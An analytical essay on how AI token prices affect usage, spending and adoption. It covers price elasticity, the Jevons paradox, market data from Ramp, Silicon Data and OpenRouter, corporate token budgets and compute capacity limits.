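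In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord predicts a noticeable slowdown in AI progress from 2027 onwards, more than in 2026, and warns that benchmarks which ignore cost may hide rising spending on reasoning. Slower progress in the best models could eventually slow the fall in prices too, because cheap models partly learn from expensive ones. For waits of more than a year or two, it is therefore safer to assume that prices will fall 5-fold or even 3-fold than 13-fold.

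## Predicting how usage, spending and adoption respond to price

Customers buy more tokens when the price falls, so a company's bill may not fall by half when its supplier halves prices. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought for a 1% change in price. It is normally negative, because people buy less when prices rise, but economists often leave out the minus sign.

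Spending is price times quantity. If the price falls by 1% and customers buy 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5 and spending falls by about 0.5%. If they buy 2% more, the elasticity is 2 and spending rises by about 1%. Spending therefore rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is greater than one.

Token prices change too much for simple percentages to work. For a constant elasticity e:

new use / old use = (old price / new price)^e

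new spending / old spending = (old price / new price)^(e − 1)

| Elasticity | Use after price halves | Spending after price halves | Use after 13-fold fall | Spending after 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 3.6 times | 0.28 times |
| 1.0 | 2 times | unchanged | 13 times | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 2.1 times | 1.07 times | 17 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.0 | 4 times | 2 times | 169 times | 13 times |

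An elasticity can be estimated from data as ln(new use / old use) divided by ln(old price / new price). This is the true elasticity only if, apart from the price, nothing that affects use changed.

### Where the extra tokens come from

Suppose a seller cuts its price from $1.00 to $0.50 per million tokens and its rivals don't react. Its monthly sales might change like this:

| Source of demand | Tokens before | Tokens after | Spending before | Spending after |
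|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support requests, same number | 6 billion | 6 billion | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Coding agents, used more | 4 billion | 10 billion | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Sorting documents, a new use | 0 | 3 billion | $0 | $1,500 |
| A new customer | 0 | 1 billion | $0 | $500 |
| Work moved from a rival | 0 | 2 billion | $0 | $1,000 |
| Total | 10 billion | 22 billion | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The seller's revenue rises by 10%, and its elasticity is ln(2.2)/ln(2), or 1.14. But the rival used to charge $2,000 for the work that moved. Including that work, the market's usage rose from 12 billion tokens to 22 billion while total spending fell from $12,000 to $11,000, so the market's elasticity is only 0.87. The elasticity for one seller or model is usually higher than the market's, because customers who switch add to that seller's sales without adding to total demand.

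Spending on a new use of AI starts abruptly, once the price is low enough for the use to pay. For example, the tokens needed to monitor a company's server logs with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4,730 a year, but the monitoring pays only if they cost less than $1,974. The company would still buy nothing if the price fell by half, but would start spending about $1,900 a year if it fell by 60%. The market's response to a price cut therefore depends on how many uses are just short of breaking even.

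To predict one company's bill after a price change:

1. List its uses of AI and what each spends on tokens.
2. For each, ask what limits the volume. It could be the price, the number of jobs, the time of the people who supervise the work, or a budget.
3. Add any postponed uses that would pay at the new price.
4. Recalculate the bill.

Applying a market-wide elasticity to a single company is a common error. For example, if a company uses AI only to answer support requests, its AI spending would fall by the same percentage as the price, however the rest of the market responded.

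### What the Jevons paradox claims

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Many people now make the same argument about AI. Fortune (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, who says companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more work, so their total spending rises.

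Rising token use alone doesn't establish the Jevons paradox, because people buy more of almost anything when it gets cheaper. Jevons's claim was about coal, the resource that engines used more efficiently, and the equivalents for AI are chips and electricity. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that if competition keeps the price equal to the cost of production, total spending measures the resources used. The paradox then requires an elasticity greater than one.

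When a seller cuts its price by accepting a lower margin, spending is a poor measure of resource use. Suppose the seller halves its price without becoming more efficient, and customers use 50% more tokens. Spending falls by 25%, but the chips do 50% more work. This isn't an example of the Jevons paradox, which requires the increase in use to come from greater efficiency.

If the cost of serving tokens fell a lot and chip use then stayed flat or fell, that would be good evidence against the paradox, provided that new uses had time to appear and the analysis accounted for anything else that changed demand. Flat spending over two months is much weaker evidence.

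Fortune's article also uses the wrong data for Slok's argument. It reports that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* from the data company Silicon Data. Despite its name, the index tracks the average price per million tokens. The price that customers paid per token had doubled, which can happen when they move to more expensive models.

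### What the market data show

No public index covers the whole market. Four partial ones are useful:

- Ramp, whose software manages company spending, tracks what US businesses on its platform pay OpenAI and Anthropic. It can see both tokens and dollars, but its customers include many technology companies.
- Silicon Data covers frontier and open-weight models from many sellers and weights them by volume. It measures price only.
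- The software company Vercel runs a gateway through which developers reach many models.
- OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, who can change models easily.

*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by October 22, Ramp's price had fallen 48% from a late-February peak of $1.22 per million tokens, and Silicon Data's had fallen 54% from $2.07 in late May. Token use on Ramp had kept rising while spending stayed flat for two months. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) gives Ramp's peak as $1.15, in March, so Ramp's historical figures may have changed between the two publications.

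Prices have fallen further since then. *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升* (中财网, 2026) puts Silicon Data's index at $0.89 in early November, 57% below its peak. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Ramp's average price fell another 21% in a month. If the earlier 48% fall includes none of that drop, Ramp's price was about 59% below its peak by early November. Spending, which had been roughly flat, rose 1.65% in October to a new high.

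Woolf reports that total spending on Vercel's gateway kept rising while the cost per token there fell to 43.3% of its April level, so token use must have grown more than 2.3-fold. Some of that growth may come from developers who were new to the gateway, so it doesn't contradict Ramp's figures.

Paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, while the average price fell by 83% and spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). But in the latest four-week comparison, use rose by 39% and spending didn't grow. OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth.

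Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes OpenRouter's elasticity as falling toward zero, but this confuses elasticity with spending growth. If the elasticity were near zero, a 28% price cut would have reduced spending by about 28%. Zero spending growth points to an elasticity of about one.

A second set of figures for November looks similar. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), paid token use rose 79% from October, the average price fell 39%, and spending rose 8%. The same calculation gives an elasticity of 1.2.

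### Why flat spending doesn't prove an elasticity of one

Demand for AI also changes for reasons other than price. Models improve, companies finish connecting them to their systems, and managers set or remove limits. If demand would have grown by a factor g at constant prices, then

spending growth = g × (old price / new price)^(e − 1)

The elasticity is above one only if spending grew by more than g. In OpenRouter's latest four-week comparison, where spending was flat and use rose by 39%, the true elasticity could have been almost anything:

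| Change in demand at constant prices | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| 20% fall | 1.7 |
| None | 1.0 |
| 10% rise | 0.7 |
| 20% rise | 0.4 |
| 39% rise | 0 |

Over the whole period from January to November, the elasticity was above one only if demand at constant prices would have grown less than 7.6-fold, and nobody knows whether it would have. The drop in OpenRouter's measure from 5.5 to 1.2 probably reflects changes in demand more than customers becoming less sensitive to price.

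Ramp's longer history supports this reading. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that token use among Ramp's customers rose 11.1-fold while spending rose 4.7-fold. (Tunguz says prices fell 43%, but those two figures imply 58%, so the 43% may cover a different period.) Token use grew so much that the price cuts can hardly explain all of the increase.

The average price per token can also fall without any seller changing its prices. The 50-step agent priced earlier on Claude Opus 5.5 processes 2.6 million tokens for $1.49, or $0.58 per million. A 100-step run processes 10.2 million for $3.98, or $0.39 per million, because a larger share of its tokens comes from the cache. If a company lengthens its runs from 50 steps to 100, its token use rises 3.9-fold and its average price falls by 32%. The usual calculation would give an elasticity of 3.5, even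 though the company wasn't responding to a price change.

Phillips quotes Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, as saying that longer agent sessions, which use cheap cached tokens, are helping to lower average prices.

To project its bill, a company needs the price of the models it will actually use. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, notes that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago, an increase of about 18-fold a year, and argues that prices have fallen almost as fast. But a 13-fold yearly fall in price applies to a fixed level of performance, and customers often move to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter hardly changed in 2025, while the median quality score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

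### Studies that estimate the elasticity

*State of AI* compares how much models on OpenRouter are used with the average price customers paid, after caching discounts. On average, a model that is 10% cheaper gets only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. *State of AI* therefore describes demand as inelastic.

That comparison can't separate price from quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, yet customers used it about 9,000 times as much. Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which hides much of the effect of price. The study doesn't claim to show cause and effect, and it reports some signs of the Jevons paradox among cheap models.

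Demirer and colleagues control for model quality by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. If one host cuts its price and gains tokens relative to the others, model quality can't explain the gain. They collected 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter in 2025, each for one model at one host, and adjusted for speed, delay and the length of text the host accepts.

| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity |
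|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| Each model on each day, and each host of a model | 1.11 |

Demirer and colleagues prefer the last estimate. Its standard error of 0.22 gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the elasticity could be below one even for a single host. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, because customers can switch hosts much more easily than they can find new uses for AI. They conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely.

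This is the best estimate available, but it has two weaknesses besides its age. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host for the customer, partly by price, so some of the measured response reflects the software's choices rather than the customer's. The method also covers only open-weight models, because the price of a closed model rarely differs between hosts, so it can't show how customers respond to price cuts by OpenAI or Anthropic.

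In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi uses the estimate to conclude that a price cut leaves a provider's revenue unchanged. That is roughly right if only one host cuts its price, but its profit would fall because it would have to serve more tokens for the same revenue. If every host cut its price, total revenue would probably fall too.

The response to price could be larger over several years. Demirer and colleagues point out that companies need time to decide whether and how to use language models, so studies of daily price changes may miss most of the effect of a lasting decline. In August 2026, OpenRouter found that average daily use of GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna was higher after temporary discounts ended than during them, mainly because of a few very large users. The discounts probably got customers to try the models, or demand was growing anyway, so a simple calculation from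 these figures would wrongly suggest that customers buy more when the price goes up.

**Switching between models.** The evidence on how easily customers change suppliers is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and barely affected rival models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* also concludes that new models seldom take customers from other developers. But Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that a new model can shift billions of dollars of business spending between providers within a month.

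Cheap models may cause more switching than expensive ones do. 中财网 reports that in one week around the start of November, token use on OpenRouter rose by 3.0% to 193.6 trillion, while use of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose by 43.3%, reaching 24.8% of the total. DeepSeek's model gained about 14.5 trillion tokens, but the marketplace gained only 5.6 trillion, so use of all other models fell by about 6%. This is only one week of data, but an analyst who looked at DeepSeek alone would have greatly overestimated the growth in demand.

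### How budgets changed behaviour in 2026

Companies' AI bills grew large enough in 2026 for managers to intervene. 许 reports that Uber used up its token budget for the year in the first four months, three times as fast as planned. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that he couldn't yet see a link between the extra tokens and better products. In 叶's *Token烧不动了？*, an AI consultant describes a client that spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits on staff use, though the client is unnamed and the story is third-hand.

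If a company always spends a fixed budget, its elasticity is exactly one. With $10,000 a month, it buys twice as many tokens when the price halves, and its spending doesn't change. So the flat spending that Ramp recorded in late summer may partly reflect limits that companies set after their spring bills. A company that is no longer limited by its budget will respond differently to the next price cut.

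Some employers had encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. 叶 describes an internal Amazon ranking called Kirorank. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, acknowledged that employees had given AI pointless tasks to raise their rank, and told them not to use AI for its own sake. Amazon and Meta both ended their leaderboards in May, according to Roytburg. Amazon replaced token counts with a measure of how much code teams put into use.

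An employee who gains from using tokens and doesn't pay for them has no reason to care about the price. Starting a leaderboard of token use raises demand at every price and ending it lowers demand, so either change can distort a price elasticity calculated from total use.

After GitHub Copilot moved to metered billing, longer requests used up more of a user's credits, so users had a reason to care about length. Microsoft also cancelled some of its employees' Claude Code subscriptions.

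Other companies kept AI but made a cheaper model the default. Kharazian told Roytburg that more of them were using mid-range models such as Terra and Sonnet, and that the frontier models' share of tokens on Ramp fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Switching models can save as much as a price cut. On Wickham's coding mix, moving half of a company's tokens from Opus 5.5 at $1.32 per million to GPT-6.1 Sol at $0.66 lowers its average price per token by 25%, and lowers its spending by the same share if Sol needs no more tokens for the same work.

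A spending forecast also has to start from the average cost per developer. 许 cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code costs an average of $13 per developer per working day, and that 90% of developers stay below $30, then concludes that a team of ten could spend more than $75,600 a year. That total assumes every developer spends $30 a day for 252 days. At the average of $13, the team would spend about $32,800. The higher figure is useful as a limit for a cautious budget.

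### How much price affects the pace of adoption

In October, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for AI, up one percentage point from September. Ramp's average price fell by 21% over roughly the same time. Even if the price cut caused the whole increase, the price elasticity of customer numbers was only about 0.08. Companies take longer than a month to adopt software, so the eventual effect may be larger.

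How much companies spend may explain this. According to Kharazian, the median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October. Halving the price would save it about $8 per employee, so token prices probably aren't what keeps it from using more. The median business in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee, up from $7,400 in July according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The same price cut would save that business $5,100 per employee each month.

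According to Ramp, that top 1% also accounts for about 80% of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these companies are in technology, finance and technical services, and many have venture capital. These few heavy users therefore mainly determine how total spending responds to price, but the spread of AI through the economy depends on everyone else.

**Tokens as a share of the cost.** A price cut matters less when tokens are a small part of what a task costs. If tokens make up a share t of the total, a 1% cut in their price lowers the cost of the task by t%. As long as each task takes the same number of tokens, the elasticity for tokens is roughly t times the elasticity for the task. Three tasks from the break-even examples show how much this matters:

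| Task | Tokens as a share of the cost of an attempt | Task elasticity needed for token spending to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a message, with no checking | nearly 100% | above 1 |
| Two-day software job | 18% | above 5.5 |
| Support request, checked by a person | 12% | above 8 |

In the last two rows, checking by people is most of the cost. A price cut could still raise spending if cheaper tokens led companies to use more of them per task, for example on longer reasoning or automatic checks. 许 cites a finding by the bank JPMorgan that a task takes about 3.5 times as many tokens once a company hands it to agents. That could raise spending a great deal, but companies might be handing tasks to agents because agents work better rather than because tokens cost less.

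**Reliability and trust.** If price were the main obstacle, companies would use far more open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that these cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet accounted for less than 30% of tokens on OpenRouter for most of 2025. Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models in the summer of 2026. Test scores may miss differences in quality, and according to whoisnnamdi, buyers may also pay for things like reliable service, privacy, support and compatible tools.

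For some tasks no price is low enough, as with the two-day software job at a success rate of 15%.

Cheaper tokens don't lower the set-up costs of integrating AI. Brookings argues that a company can recover these costs only if it has enough work to spread them over. MIT FutureTech, reporting on a workshop of economists, also says that fixed costs drive companies' decisions to automate. According to a later version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, the applications that would turn models into usable products are still at an early stage in most industries.

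Customer support may be an exception. On Ramp, support teams' share of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. In the break-even example, a tenfold price cut adds only five cents to the saving on each answer. If real support teams face similar costs, better models and finished products are more likely than lower prices to explain the growth.

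People still start most of the work that businesses give to AI. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use on Ramp fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary company card payments, and well below the 14.3% that would result if agents worked evenly through the week.

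Employees don't have more time to write requests and check results when tokens get cheaper. Lower prices can help employees who know how to run several agents at once, but a company whose staff lack that skill would gain more from training than from a discount.

### When computing capacity sets the limit

Customers can't use more tokens than sellers can generate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. OpenRouter's 44-fold growth in ten months therefore can't be typical of the market, unless customers everywhere moved to much smaller models. Much of OpenRouter's growth probably came from developers moving work there from other sellers.

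When capacity is full, a lower price leads to queues or usage limits instead of more use. Demirer and colleagues saw a small sign of this in their data, where hosts with more tokens to process tended to be slower. When capacity limits use, measured sales understate what customers would have bought at the lower price.

The elasticity can also be used the other way round, to estimate the price at which sellers could just fill their chips. If capacity grows by a factor K and demand at constant prices by a factor g:

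old price / new price = (K / g)^(1/e)

With K at 4.6 and an elasticity of 1.1, the results are:

| Growth in demand at constant prices | Price change that fills the capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 75% fall |
| 3-fold | 32% fall |
| 6-fold | 27% rise |

So the average price could rise even while capacity grows quickly and engineers keep finding savings. An elasticity of 1.1 is probably too high for the whole market, and a lower one would make all three price changes larger. The example also treats all tokens as equally hard to generate, so it can't predict the price of a particular model.

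Chip capacity looks less likely to limit simple work than the most demanding work. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates, in a report summarised by Stewart, that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on a cheaper model. No one knows whether customers will want that many agents.

### When cheaper tokens would speed adoption

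Price cuts should have the most effect on work where tokens are most of the cost and a program can check the result, such as searching a large archive or testing many versions of a program. The company must also have already connected the model to its systems, so that it can expand the work without another project, and the seller must have spare capacity. If many such uses are just short of breaking even, a modest price cut could increase use sharply.

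A company that has reached its token budget will also do more work after a price cut, without spending more. Cheap tokens can help with reliability too, if a second model can check the first one's work for a few cents and replace an expensive human review.

Lower token prices would do little for a company that has no software connecting the model to its work, or whose staff have no time to supervise more of the model's output. They would also do little where errors are costly and only an expert can find them. If a legal review uses $2 of tokens and $200 of a lawyer's time for checking, free tokens would lower its cost by about 1%, while a model reliable enough to halve the checking would lower it by almost 50%.
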